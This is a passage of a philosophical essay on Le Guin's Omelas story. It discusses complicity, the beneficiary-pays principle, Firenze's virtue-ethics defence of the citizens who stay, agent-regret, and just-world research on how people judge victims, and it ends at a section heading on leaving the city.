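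| The person who has left | No longer helps, but still fails to prevent | Accountable for any past participation | Said nothing, though leaving may express an objection | Leaving alone is not enough |

On all the accounts, the keeper is guilty and the flute player is innocent. The narrator remarks that the flute player could make no joyful music without the child in the cellar, but that shows only that the flute player benefits. Citizens who learn about the child would become complicit gradually. A ten-year-old who learned the truth yesterday is hardly as responsible as the adults who told him and explained why nobody may help.

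Attitudes are a problem for causal accounts of complicity. A citizen might never go near the cellar but toast the terms of the bargain alone every evening. Because he contributes nothing, he bears no blame for complicity under Lepora and Goodin's factors, however fully he shares the keepers' purpose. A visitor who felt ashamed but kept silent would bear more blame. We could say that the citizen has a bad character but is not complicit, which seems right as long as his toasts never encourage anyone.

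Kutz's account bases complicity on participatory intention, so it excuses people who avoid forming an attitude. A citizen may train herself never to think about the child and enjoy the festival with no collective purpose in mind. She then lacks a participatory intention, but having trained herself this way looks like a poor excuse. "Conniving" describes her better, and Young's model gives her a way to respond to the injustice.

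The complicity of people who leave Omelas is the least settled case. Marit van de Warenburg, in an entry for the Perpetrator Studies Network, reads the story as showing that they cannot escape responsibility, because they cannot step outside collective violence. They do remain responsible for what they did before they left, but whether leaving ends their complicity depends partly on what else they could have done.

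### Whether one person's presence matters

If a citizen whose only involvement is knowing about the child moved to another town, a keeper would still fill the child's bowl, and the child would not notice that the citizen had left. The same is true of almost everyone at the festival, so it is hard to see what they could be responsible for by staying.

A visitor to the child may have good reasons for keeping quiet, but she cannot argue that her silence makes no difference. Under the city's terms, one kind word to the child would end the city's happiness and remove the only reason for keeping the child locked up. Lawford-Smith observes that a large injustice could, in principle, depend on each of the many people involved, although abuse in the world's factories does not. In Omelas, the injustice does depend on each person who reaches the cellar door. Each visitor has a veto, like a voter in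 a group that can act only if everyone agrees, and she declines to use it by keeping quiet.

Kutz would reply that people who stay away from the cellar are still complicit if they participate in what the city's keepers do, but it is unclear whether living in a city counts as participating. It may in Omelas, where the citizens know the terms, teach them to their children, and obey the rule against kindness to keep the city happy. In *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, Garrath Williams (2018) takes a broader view, with climate change as his main example. He argues that people give moral support to a harmful way of life by carrying on with it, whatever they intend and even when they have no innocent alternative. He hesitates to call this guilt, because they have so few opportunities to avoid taking part. The citizens of Omelas have at least one more opportunity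 than most of his readers, because they can leave the city.

Another reply is based on fairness. A passenger who rides a half-empty tram without a ticket does not affect whether it runs, but she takes advantage of the passengers who paid. If some citizens of Omelas gave up the festival to campaign for the child, it would likewise be unfair for others who shared their view to leave all the sacrifices to them. This is persuasive once a campaign exists, but nobody in the story has started one. Until then, the citizens are not taking advantage of one another, since they all enjoy the same city at the child's expense. The child has a legitimate complaint about that, but benefiting from a wrong is different from contributing to it.

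The citizens could also make a difference together. Lawford-Smith doubts that an unorganised crowd can have a duty to do so. If one of the world's consumers said that we should stop exploiting the poor, another could reasonably ask who "we" are. But the people of Omelas organise processions, horse races and the child's daily feeding, so they could presumably organise a meeting. Each of them may then have a duty to help bring one about, even though it could go ahead without any particular person. This reply supports a responsibility to act, much like the one Young describes, but it does not show that someone who has lived quietly in Omelas for thirty years is to blame for the child's misery during that time.

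### Buying from abusive factories

The objection is just as troublesome outside fiction. Shifts in some clothing factories last fourteen hours or more, and Young reports that the workers' wages often make up less than 6 per cent of the retail price, or less than $1.20 on a $20 shirt. Shoppers may know this and still think that one shirt makes no difference.

Lawford-Smith first argues that shoppers are at most complicit in the abuse, and that the companies are the principal wrongdoers. Shoppers' combined demand helps to cause the abuse, but they cannot be responsible as a group because they have no way of making decisions together. They also do not plan the abuse with the companies, though a few very influential customers of small luxury firms might. She then compares Kutz's account of complicity with Lepora and Goodin's.

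Lawford-Smith's argument against Kutz begins with a rugby match. Manu hears that some workmates want to play in a park, and he asks a group of picnickers to move to make room. This makes him a participant in the match. If he also shouts at the picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad, Kutz seems committed to holding the players accountable for that too, because he thinks participants share in what each of them does for the common end. Lawford-Smith finds this implausible. If a keeper in Omelas lost his temper and kicked the child harder than the terms required, it would also seem wrong to hold every citizen accountable for the extra force.

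Kutz could try to avoid this by holding individuals accountable for what the group does without holding the group accountable for what each individual does. Lawford-Smith replies that shoppers would then escape accountability altogether, because the companies' injustices are not the shoppers' shared project, and hardly anyone buys a shirt to take part in a collective failure to resist them. She therefore prefers Lepora and Goodin's account.

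The first half of her argument is stronger than the second, though a defender of Kutz could reply that spitting in the salad was no part of the plan to play rugby. If Kutz's account clears ordinary shoppers, that counts against it only if we already know they are complicit. His account can include the citizens of Omelas more easily, since keeping the terms could be a shared project and buying shirts is not.

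Lepora and Goodin require a causal contribution for complicity, so Lawford-Smith has to show that shoppers make one. A shop may reorder a shirt only after selling a hundred, so most purchases have no effect and one triggers an order for a hundred more. A shopper who doesn't know where her purchase falls has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the order. Over a hundred independent purchases like this, she triggers one order on average and has about a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one. Lawford-Smith concludes that regular shoppers are complicit "on expectation". They may also connive at the abuse or condone it, unless they have an excuse such as being too poor to buy anything else.

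Katz points out that the real chances may be much smaller. In an example from Mark Budolfson, a producer always makes 20,000 shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would increase production if sales reached 18,000, but they never have. One more sale in such a market has almost no chance of affecting how many he makes.

Katz therefore argues that a purchase can contribute without making a difference. Suppose ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single rock was necessary, but it is hard to believe that none of the throwers did anything wrong. Similarly, if a proposal needs three votes and gets four, every vote is one of the causes of its passing, because each vote can be combined with two others to make a group of three that would fall short without it.

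Katz applies this to Carla, who buys a dress made by enslaved children from the chain Big Box. The chain sells a million of these dresses a year and would stop stocking them only if sales fell below ten thousand. Carla's purchase and 9,999 others would be just enough to keep the dresses on sale, so she contributes to the wrong. If shoppers were complicit only when their purchases made a difference, a shopper could avoid complicity by buying a slave-made dress from Big Box instead of from a market trader, who would notice the lost sale.

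This makes Carla complicit, but only slightly. Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the wrong by the size of the contribution, so the result may be small even for slavery if the contribution is minute. Katz thinks that if Carla could buy an equally good, fairly made dress at the same price, she should. If the fair dress cost three times as much and her family had little money, buying from Big Box might be permissible. If she could easily afford the difference, Katz is less certain and looks for reasons besides causation. Buying the Big Box dress may conflict with Carla's own values, make her more indifferent to wrongdoing, or show disregard for the enslaved workers. Katz regards this disregard as a form of offence but does not call it a clear moral wrong.

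Katz's argument does not apply to everyone in Omelas. Shoppers give the company money, but festival-goers send nothing to the cellar. A few keepers are enough to hold the child there, and no number of dancers could do it without them, so the dancers are unlike the rock throwers unless the keepers depend on public support. Lepora and Goodin give an example of such dependence, a thief who would not have stolen a painting if nobody had been ready to sell it for him. If the keepers would unlock the door once fewer than a thousand citizens wanted the child kept there, every citizen who let the keepers know they wanted this would contribute in the same way as Carla. If the keepers would carry on whatever the public thought, the support of a citizen who stays away from the cellar would contribute nothing, and a charge of complicity would have to rest on participation, silence or failure to stop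 the keepers.

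## Benefiting from a wrong one did not commit

A newborn in Omelas has not fed the child, kicked it or kept quiet about it, so she is not complicit on any account. Yet she will grow up healthy and well fed because the child is miserable. Complicity requires doing or failing to do something, which benefiting does not. Some philosophers defend the beneficiary-pays principle, which holds that benefiting from a wrong is enough to create a duty to the victim, even if the benefit came unasked. A newborn has no duties yet, so the principle would apply to her only when she was old enough to understand why she is so healthy.

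### A stolen car

Barry and Wiens describe a case in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who doesn't know it was stolen. Bill then disappears and leaves nothing that John could claim. Susan has done nothing wrong, but when she learns the truth she has to return the car, or its value if she no longer has it. It makes little difference if Bill keeps John's car and gives Susan his own old one, since he can spare it only because of the theft.

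Some benefits that follow from a wrong create no debt. In another of their examples, two people take shelter in a café during a terrorist bombing, meet, and start a very profitable business. They would not have met without the bomb, but it seems far-fetched that they owe the injured a share of the profits. The citizens of Omelas are more like Susan, because the child's misery directly produces their good fortune. But unlike the car Susan has, which is John's, the harvests of Omelas never belonged to the victim.

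### Condemning a wrong and keeping the proceeds

Daniel Butt defends the principle in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) with a story about an island. Four people each own a quarter of it and need 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, and the others grow 200 each. D then secretly diverts the underground river towards her own land but makes a mistake, so B harvests 400 kilos while C and D get nothing. D kills herself, and C will die without help. A has the most to spare, but Butt thinks B should provide the 200 kilos, because B's surplus came from the wrong that ruined C.

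Butt argues that people who condemn an act for harming someone are committed to undoing the harm where they can. If they refuse because they have profited, he writes, "The refusal undermines the condemnation." In a later paper, *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, he imagines that a bully throws someone's ball over the fence and it ends up with a neighbour. The neighbour agrees that the bully did wrong and wishes it had never happened, but will not give the ball back.

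Butt argues that beneficiaries never have to pay so much that they end up worse off than if the wrong had not happened. He discusses an example from Robert Fullinwider, a critic of the principle that beneficiaries should pay, in which a man's enemy tricks a construction crew into paving the neighbour's driveway instead of the man's. Fullinwider thinks the neighbour owes nothing for a benefit he never requested. Butt replies that it would be unfair to charge the neighbour the full £500 cost, but if the new surface is worth £200 to him, he can pay the man £200 and be no worse off than before.

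The appeal to consistency seems to demand as much from people who did not benefit. A traveller who condemns the cellar and could help, but does nothing, also looks inconsistent. Butt can answer that only a beneficiary refuses to help in order to keep what she gained from the wrong. Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy* reports a different objection, that by the same reasoning a victim who declined compensation would undermine her own condemnation of the wrong, yet nobody thinks victims have a duty to accept compensation. This objection is less serious than it looks, because the victim gives up her own claim, while the beneficiary keeps a gain at someone else's expense.

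In Omelas, Butt's argument works best against the young people who weep over the child and then stay. Citizens who have stopped condemning the arrangement can enjoy it without inconsistency, so Butt would first have to convince them that they are wronging the child.

### How much to give up

Goodin and Barry ask more of beneficiaries in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*. Suppose you discover at fifty that your father bribed an official to get you into Harvard. The applicant who lost the place became a mechanic, was in and out of jail, and had a fairly unhappy life. You cannot give back an education, so they think you should give up its cash value to you, even if a fire has destroyed the waiting list and you can't tell which of 1,000 rejected applicants lost the place. If ten students got in through bribes and only one applicant lost a place, they say all ten should give up everything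 they gained. That would be far more than the victim needs, and the surplus could pay for measures against bribery.

Omelas also has many beneficiaries and one victim. In the invented figures, each citizen is 30 points better off than in an ordinary town, and the child is 1,050 points worse off. If citizens could transfer welfare directly, each could give about a hundredth of a point to make up the child's loss. Butt would ask for no more, because he thinks beneficiaries must give up their gains only where this lessens or repairs the effects of the wrong. Goodin and Barry would presumably ask for all 30 points.

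Barry and Wiens give a reason to side with Butt. Suppose that Bill sells the stolen car and gives Susan the money, but John later gets full compensation from Bill. Susan no longer seems to owe John anything. If she may keep the money, then benefiting from a wrong is not enough to oblige someone to give up the benefit.

A separate problem is that the baby might not exist if nobody had ever locked up a child, since the city's history would have been different and her parents might never have met. It is then hard to say that the wrong made her better off. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* discusses this objection in connection with climate change, since industrialisation also affected who was born. One of its replies is that people can still benefit from policies that continue during their own lives. In Omelas, too, the baby would still exist if somebody freed the child tomorrow, so her unusually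 good health from then on is a benefit she gets from the child's continued imprisonment.

### Keeping a benefit and sustaining a harm

Barry and Wiens hold that an innocent beneficiary owes the victim something if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains a wrongful harm, so benefiting alone does not create a duty. Susan sustains such a harm by keeping something to which John has a claim. People can also sustain a harm by keeping what they gained through a practice that violates someone's claims. In their example, the senior members of a law firm make it harder for women to win promotion. Even if no particular woman can say that a particular man has her job, the promoted men sustain the wrong as long as the women's claims remain unresolved and the men neither compensate them nor work for reform. If a court makes the firm compensate the women fully and change its practices, the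 men may keep their jobs.

The baby's case is more like the law firm's, because nobody took her health from the child and gave it to her. She gains from an arrangement that violates the child's claims every day, and once she is old enough to act, she will help to sustain the harm if she does nothing about it. Barry and Wiens regard sustaining a harm as a way of contributing to it, which brings benefiting much closer to complicity. But it is a stretch to say that someone dancing at the festival sustains the harm. John has no car because Susan has it, whereas the child would be no better off if the dancer lost her good health.

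### Benefits people choose

According to Lawford-Smith, Avia Pasternak thinks that beneficiaries may owe more than they gained if they know that they benefit, actively seek the benefit, desire it, or could avoid it without unreasonable sacrifice but do not. An essay on the Uehiro Centre's blog calls the extra amount a "voluntary beneficiary penalty".

A flute player who has never heard of the child would owe no penalty, and a ten-year-old who has just heard of it can hardly move to another town. An adult who stays partly for the harvests knows about the benefit and wants it. Whether she could avoid it without giving up too much depends on what she would leave behind. Goodin and Pasternak, in *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, add that people who cannot avoid a benefit may still do wrong by intending, in certain ways, to profit from it. A farmer in Omelas can't refuse good weather, but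 he may do wrong if he plants a larger vineyard because he expects the child to stay in the cellar.

### Whether need or contribution explains the duty

Some critics agree that B should feed C but deny that this is because B benefited. Robert Huseby rejects the beneficiary-pays principle in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015). He accepts many of its verdicts but thinks many of them hold for other reasons. For example, C is starving, and John still has a claim to his car. In Omelas, the child's desperate need and the citizens' part in its treatment might explain everything they owe the child.

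Carl Knight, in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013), suggests that luck explains why someone who benefits from a wrong should help its victim. Luck egalitarians think it unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of risks they did not choose to take. On this view, the beneficiary should help because he was lucky and the victim was unlucky. Knight then imagines a bystander who is as well off as the beneficiary because of natural talent, and an unfortunate person who is as badly off as the victim because he lacks talent. If luck is what matters, the bystander owes as much as the beneficiary, and the unfortunate person has as good a claim to help as the victim.

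*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* replies that luck cannot explain who is owed the duty. The men at the law firm should make amends to the women there, rather than to anyone who has had bad luck. Duus-Otterström calls the principle "source sensitive" because it links people who gained from a wrong to those who lost from the same wrong, and notes that its advocates often fail to explain why this link matters.

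Testing whether benefiting matters by itself requires a case in which the victim is not in need and the beneficiary did not contribute to the wrong. Butt describes a man who comes home to find that a topiarist has cut his hedge into a peacock. The man had wanted exactly this and is ready to pay £1,000 for it. He then learns that his neighbour has already paid for the work, and that her enemy sent the topiarist to the wrong garden. Butt reports that audiences are sharply divided over whether the man must give her the £1,000.

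A smaller debt may be easier to judge. Suppose an official unfairly keeps a healthy, cheerful child away from a festival, and this somehow gives one visiting family a perfect day. The child is not in need and the family did nothing wrong. But if the family found out afterwards, they would have a little more reason than the other visitors to bring the child some cake. So benefiting seems to matter a little here. In the cellar, need and contribution probably matter far more than benefiting, except for someone like the baby, who will one day owe the child more than an equally rich stranger does.

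### When the terms forbid compensation

The usual remedies for benefiting from a wrong are to return what was received, compensate the victim or stop accepting the benefit. Citizens of Omelas cannot return ten years of good weather or a childhood without fevers, and it is hard to refuse either while living there. They also cannot pay the child the cash equivalent, because the terms forbid any kindness to the child, even a blanket.

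The citizens could save some of their gains for the child's later use, as an employer might set aside wages for a worker who has gone missing. But the narrator never says that the child will leave the cellar, and if it dies there, it will never receive the savings. If someone frees it, the savings may vanish with the rest of the city's prosperity, although money kept in another town might survive. Saving therefore makes sense only for citizens who expect somebody to free the child. It lets the others feel that they are paying, even though the child gets nothing.

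The citizens could also use their gains to help people other than the child. The terms forbid kindness to the child but not to its mother, whose voice it remembers. If somebody took the child from her by force, she is a victim too, and the citizens could at least look after her. If Holbo is right that one child follows another, there may be other bereaved families to help.

Helping people outside the city would do more good, but it would not settle the debt to the child, just as Susan could not repay John by giving the price of his car to a hospital. Goodin and Barry see no problem in using the proceeds of past bribes to prevent future ones, but the wrong in Omelas is still going on, and spending its proceeds on outsiders could make it harder to end. If a hospital in the next valley depended on the city's wealth, its patients would have a reason to want the child kept where it is.

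A citizen can refuse luxuries such as the festival and the pastries. She can't refuse the sunshine, and she could give up her daughter's good health only by making her ill. Barry and Wiens think a man should turn down a promotion that he owes to discrimination, even if this is a significant sacrifice and another man will get the promotion instead. By the same reasoning, the citizen should probably give up what she can. On Butt's view, she need do so only if it helps the child. It might help if she refused in public and explained why, because other citizens might then question the terms, but refusing in private would change nothing.

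Leaving Omelas is the only way to stop receiving all the benefits that depend on the child's suffering, including the good weather. But someone who leaves keeps the health and education that Omelas gave her, and the child receives nothing in return.

### A reason to leave or a reason to end the arrangement

Pasternak's account suggests that the duty is to stop taking advantage of the wrong. That would give a citizen a reason to leave, because she cannot stop while she lives in Omelas. But leaving would not fulfil a duty to repair the harm to the victim. Susan could stop profiting from the theft by abandoning the car beside a road, but John would still have no car. The duty to repair seems more important, because the child's complaint is about its own life, and other people do not answer that complaint by keeping their own lives pure.

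The citizens cannot compensate the child while the arrangement lasts, so they have a reason to end it. Once the child was out of the cellar and the city had lost its special happiness, they could feed the child, nurse it and apologise, because doing so would put nothing further at risk.

Butt's limit would not excuse the citizens if a rescue merely turned Omelas into an ordinary town, because they would lose only what the terms had given them. If the rescue brought famine, they would lose more than that, so their duty as beneficiaries could not require it. Some would object that they had built their lives around the harvests. Barry and Wiens allow that Susan may owe less if she innocently made plans that depended on the car, but not if she suspected something was wrong with the gift. Most citizens of Omelas have known about the child since they were twelve or younger, so only the young could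 use this excuse.

But a beneficiary's duty concerns her own gains. A citizen who opened the cellar alone would give up her 30 points and take 30 from everyone else, including babies who do not have such a duty yet. She could say that she was making the adults fulfill their duties, but Butt leaves open whether anyone may enforce them. The citizens' duties as beneficiaries give them a good reason to end the arrangement together, but are a weaker justification for one citizen to end it without asking the others.

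## Staying and accepting the terms

Most citizens of Omelas stay without trying to end the arrangement, and in time they stop objecting to it. They could defend this by saying that the city's happiness outweighs the child's misery. They could also defend it without adding up anyone's welfare, by appealing to virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that is mainly concerned with people's character and whether their lives as a whole are good.

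### Firenze's defence

Paul Firenze, a philosopher at the Wentworth Institute of Technology, defends the citizens in *‘[T]hey, Like the Child, Are Not Free’*. He argues that those who stay live by a better moral system than those who leave, for five reasons:

1. Everyone imposes on others. In the *Analects*, Confucius's disciple Zigong says that he wants neither to impose on others nor to have them impose on him. Confucius replies that this is "quite beyond your reach". Firenze thinks it is beyond everyone's reach, because people depend on one another.
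2. The citizens are flourishing, which in Aristotle's sense means that their lives are good over their whole course and not just pleasant from day to day. They can do this because they grew up in a society that taught them to be virtuous.
3. They know what their happiness costs and accept it. The child reminds them that their happiness depends on other people and that other people's happiness depends on them. Firenze believes that this makes them compassionate and gives them their moral strength.
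4. Those who leave misunderstand freedom. Like Zigong, they want to escape other people's demands, whereas real freedom means doing the best we can within limits that we cannot remove.
5. Those who leave have no better society to go to.

Firenze supports the last claim by considering the options of those who leave. If they lived alone, they would be outside morality, since morality concerns how we treat others. If they joined a society like ours, they would still find people suffering for the happiness of others. They could set up a state like the one Thomas Hobbes described, in which the ruler has all the power, or one based on John Locke's ideas, in which Firenze expects people to cooperate only out of self-interest. Or they could build a "New Omelas" with everything good about the old city and no child in a cellar. But the first child would still be in its cellar, and the founders would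 remember it as an example of how not to treat people. Firenze sees little difference between the founders and the citizens who stay, who also learn from the child how to treat others.

Firenze does not claim that the citizens are morally perfect. He allows that releasing the child "may end up being the most moral thing one could do", and he hopes that the citizens will eventually do it together. So even if all five claims are true, they only support staying over leaving, and do not show that accepting the terms is better than freeing the child.

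Many citizens could give a reason for staying that Firenze does not mention. If a nurse with two small children left, she would let down her children and her patients without helping the child in the cellar. That is a strong reason for her to stay, but it is not a reason to accept the terms. She could stay for her patients' sake and still hate what happens in the cellar.

### Dependence and torment

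Firenze is right that nobody can live without imposing on others. Babies wake their parents, sick people need nursing, and everyone in a city eats food that somebody else grew. *Should We Walk Away From Omelas?* (2022), which discusses his defence, says that the story forces us to ask how much imposition is permissible. Firenze never gives a limit. If knowing about the suffering and accepting it were enough to justify it, the citizens could keep ten children in cellars, and might even become more compassionate as a result.

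Zigong's conversation with Confucius also sets no limit, but another passage in the *Analects* comes close to setting one. Zigong asks for one word to live by, and Confucius recommends reciprocity, which he explains as not imposing on others what you do not want yourself. No citizen would want to live in the cellar. Even if we can't avoid imposing on others altogether, that doesn't mean we may impose anything we like.

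Firenze describes the impositions in Omelas as reciprocal because the citizens, in return for what they take from the child, bear grief and the burden of knowing about it. But the child gets nothing from their suffering, just as the victim of a theft gets nothing back when the thief lies awake feeling sorry.

A defender could reply that dependence is often one-sided, since some people are so ill or disabled that they will never repay the care they receive, and nobody thinks less of the arrangement. That is true, but in those cases the people who can do least for themselves receive the most help. In Omelas, the child is the most dependent person, and everyone else benefits from its suffering. Anyone who thinks human dependence matters to ethics should be especially concerned about the child.

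Ordinary societies also contain people who suffer and get almost nothing back, so Firenze is right to warn those who leave against feeling superior. But an ordinary town does not forbid its people to comfort those who suffer. Someone who moved there could take soup to a neglected child without ruining the harvest. The founders of New Omelas would learn from the first child's misery, but their happiness would not depend on that misery continuing.

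Firenze also describes the terms in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He praises the citizens for working with "the world as we find it", as if the terms were a fact of nature, but he also compares the terms to social norms and says at the end that the citizens made them. If the citizens made the terms, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that they are doing their best within limits they did not choose. They would be right about their limits if the terms were a fact of nature, but then Firenze would have less reason to expect that they will one day free the child and go on flourishing.

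### Compassion that stops at the cellar door

Le Guin's narrator says of the citizens, "They know compassion", and suggests that their tears and anger may be the true source of the splendour of their lives. Firenze relies heavily on this passage. But for Aristotle, virtuous people have the right feelings towards the right people and act on them in the right way, so feeling sorry for someone is not yet a virtue. The citizens are gentle with their own children, who are already healthy and loved, but not with the child in the cellar, who needs gentleness far more.

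Compassion can be real even when it achieves nothing. A doctor after an earthquake may have to leave one patient to die because she can save three others in the same time. We would not call her heartless if she wanted to help him and went back as soon as she could. A citizen who believes that a rescue would kill other people's children could be in a similar position. She holds back out of concern for those children, and she shows compassion for the child in the cellar by still wanting to help it and being ready to do so if she ever can.

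But this defence does not cover citizens who accept the terms for the sake of the music and the weather. It also weakens as a citizen's feelings fade, because a doctor who stopped thinking about the dying man once she had a good reason to leave him would seem less compassionate than one who kept looking for a way to reach him.

Praising the child's effect on the citizens' character is also troubling. Firenze calls the child "an anchor, a constant living reminder" of how people depend on each other. If so, the citizens use its misery for moral education as well as for good harvests. They could also learn the lesson without keeping the child there, as people elsewhere become gentle by nursing a sick brother or by remembering a cruelty that has ended.

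A similar problem affects the claim that the citizens flourish. They have health, friends, skill and learning, which Aristotle thought a good life needed. But he also thought that flourishing consisted mainly in acting virtuously, and he counted justice among the virtues. So we can't tell whether the citizens flourish until we know whether they treat the child justly. Firenze cannot use their flourishing to show that they are right to stay, because anyone who thinks they wrong the child will deny that they flourish.

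### Regret after a justified choice

The narrator is sure there is no guilt in Omelas. If the citizens are wrong to keep the child locked up, they ought to feel guilty. But if a citizen is right to accept the terms, perhaps because a rescue would cause a famine, it is less obvious whether she should feel anything when she thinks of the child.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who believed that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bernard Williams*, 2006), wrote a good deal about feelings of this kind. In his best-known example, a sober, careful lorry driver travelling at a safe speed runs over a child who has run out in front of him. Williams thought the driver would feel something worse than a bystander's sorrow, because he was the one who hit the child. He called this feeling agent-regret. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman,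 2014) explains that it resembles self-reproach even though the driver has done nothing blameworthy, so one may doubt whether it makes sense. Most philosophers who discuss the example agree that the driver should not feel guilty, because guilt implies that he acted wrongly. But Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily.

Agent-regret fits a traveller who has helped to feed the child without knowing what the food was for, but it fits the informed citizens less well, because the child's misery is no accident. Williams's discussion of Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon* is closer to their case. Contrary winds are keeping the Greek fleet in harbour, and King Agamemnon kills his daughter Iphigenia so that it can sail to Troy. He has duties to his expedition and to his daughter, and he cannot fulfil both. Williams argued that when duties conflict, choosing one does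 not make the other disappear. When someone breaks a promise to save a life, the promise still matters, and she owes an apology. Conflicting beliefs are different, because a passenger who learns that her train leaves at nine stops believing that it leaves at ten and has nothing to regret.

Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why we should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. The objection is fair, because we often feel no such regret. Someone who takes the shorter road home need not regret missing the prettier one. In Omelas, the missing step could be that the defeated reason is a person's claim to help. The citizens' reasons for leaving the child in the cellar do not satisfy that claim, and the child is still asking to be let out. A citizen who felt no regret would be treating the claim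 as a mere preference, like wanting to take the prettier road.

If this is right, a citizen who is justified in staying need not feel guilty, but she should feel lasting regret and a wish to make amends. The story leaves it unclear whether the people of Omelas feel anything like this. The young stop weeping once they accept the terms, but the narrator also says that "often enough an adult comes, or comes back, to see the child". People who had stopped caring would have little reason to come back, so perhaps some citizens still regret what they have accepted.

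A utilitarian might call this regret a waste. In the invented city of 100,000, if regret lowered the welfare of each of the 99,999 other citizens by one point, total welfare would fall by 99,999 points and the child would gain nothing. One answer is that citizens who regret the terms are more likely to notice if the terms change, or if someone finds that they never held, and an early discovery would end the child's misery sooner.

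That answer gives regret a use, but regret also seems to matter for its own sake. Suppose a widower could take a pill on the morning of his wife's funeral and feel cheerful all day. Most people in his place would not want the pill, even though they would suffer less, because grief is part of having loved someone. In the same way, a citizen might reasonably prefer a somewhat sadder life in which she took the child's misery seriously to perfect happiness in which she did not. The happiness of Omelas still has some worth without regret, since the friendships and the music are real. But it is less worth having because it depends partly on people not responding to something terrible they know about.

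### How the young come to accept the terms

The young visitors at first want to help the child. They come to accept the terms, though the child's conditions have not changed, mainly by deciding that it is too damaged to enjoy freedom. They also decide that it is too uncouth to respond to kind treatment, and even that it would be wretched without darkness and its own excrement to sit in.

Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, report an experiment on how people respond to suffering they cannot stop. Female students at the University of Kentucky thought they were in a study of recognising emotions. They watched another student try to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and apparently get painful electric shocks when she made mistakes. She was an actor on a ten-minute videotape and received no shocks. The students then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable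 to unlikable. The researchers subtracted the rating each student had given herself earlier, so a negative score means the student rated the victim lower than herself. The results for the 72 students whose answers they analysed were as follows.

| What the observers believed | Number of observers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| They had voted to pay her instead of shocking her in the next session, and the vote had succeeded | 14 | −5.07 |
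| The shocks happened in the past, and she was now fine | 10 | −11.10 |
| The experiment was over | 14 | −12.85 |
| They had voted on what would happen to her next, but did not know the result | 11 | −25.18 |
| She would get more shocks in a second session | 14 | −25.78 |
| She had reluctantly agreed to the shocks so that the observers could get their course credit | 9 | −34.00 |

Observers who expected the shocks to continue thought much less of the victim than observers who knew they had rescued her. Voting to help her made almost no difference to their opinion of her unless they knew the vote had succeeded. Lerner and Simmons attributed this to a need to believe in a just world, in which people get what they deserve. Someone who cannot stop an innocent person's suffering can protect this belief by deciding that she is not such a good person.

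Some of the evidence is weaker than its reputation. In the experiment, observers rated a victim whose suffering would continue about 13 points lower on average than one whose suffering was over. People often describe this difference as a finding, but it was not statistically reliable. Only nine students saw the victim who suffered for their sake. They gave her the lowest scores on both of the experiment's measures, but the difference from the students who thought the experiment was over was reliable on only one.

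Of the 65 students whose written comments were clearly positive or negative about the experiment, 40 were positive, and they gave the victim an average score of −24.35. Those who condemned the experiment gave her an average of −5.16. It looks as though students who criticised either the victim or her treatment had less need to criticise the other. But the comments don't show which came first, and some students may have condemned the experiment because they already liked the victim.

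### What later studies found

Researchers repeated the experiment with similar methods in the late 1960s and 1970s and usually got similar results, but later results were less consistent. Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined 55 studies with 5,947 participants and found a small average effect of 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a person who has seen a greater injustice will think worse of the victim than a person who has seen a lesser one about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The true effect may be smaller, because published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones.

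The effect was much larger in studies where the suffering seemed to be happening at that moment, but most of those studies were old, so changing attitudes to victims might explain the difference. Dawtry and colleagues therefore ran two new experiments. In one, 561 people either watched security footage of a real robbery or assault, or read a description of it. Those who watched the footage rated the victim less favourably relative to themselves, but not when they rated the victim alone. In the other, with 801 people, the footage lowered ratings of an innocent victim but not of a victim described as a drug dealer.

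Other studies have found the reverse. Jordan and Kouchaki's *Virtuous Victims* (2021), which covers 17 experiments with 9,676 people, found that people often see victims of wrongdoing as more moral than others who behaved the same way. In *Are Victims Virtuous or Vilified?*, Rawlings, Cook and colleagues report evidence that people are becoming less inclined to think badly of victims and may even be starting to glorify them.

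Kay and colleagues suggested in *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* (2005) that glorifying victims might also help people accept an unjust arrangement. This would fit a citizen who reveres the child as the source of the city's music and science. But when Kakimoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in Japan, they did not find the predicted effects, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

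Together, these studies show that people sometimes think less of a victim they cannot help, especially when they see the suffering. This plausibly describes the young people who visit the cellar, and it suggests that they may be more likely to devalue the child than citizens who only know it is there. The comparison is inexact because the students rated an adult's personality, while the citizens judge what a neglected child can still enjoy. The citizens also do not say that the child deserves its misery, only that freedom would come too late to help it.

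### Why the explanation does not refute the belief

Comfort may be the reason the citizens believe the child is beyond help, but the belief could still be true. A mother may believe her son is innocent because she could not bear his guilt, and he may still be innocent. To find out, one would look at the evidence about the crime. In Omelas, the evidence would include what years of hunger, fear and isolation do to a child, and some of it may support the citizens.

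The psychological explanation does weaken their agreement as evidence. If most people in Omelas would come to believe that the child was beyond help whether or not it was, the fact that thousands believe it gives us almost no reason to think it is true. The same problem affects their critics. Readers who want the child rescued have a motive for believing that it would recover, because a rescue that ruined the city and barely helped the child would be much harder to recommend.

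A citizen who suspected her own motives could look for better evidence. She could take the train to another town and ask a doctor who has treated neglected children how many recovered and how long it took. This would not break the terms or endanger the harvest, because it involves no kindness to the child in the cellar. The narrator describes people who brood over the child for years, but mentions nobody who does this.

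## Leaving the city

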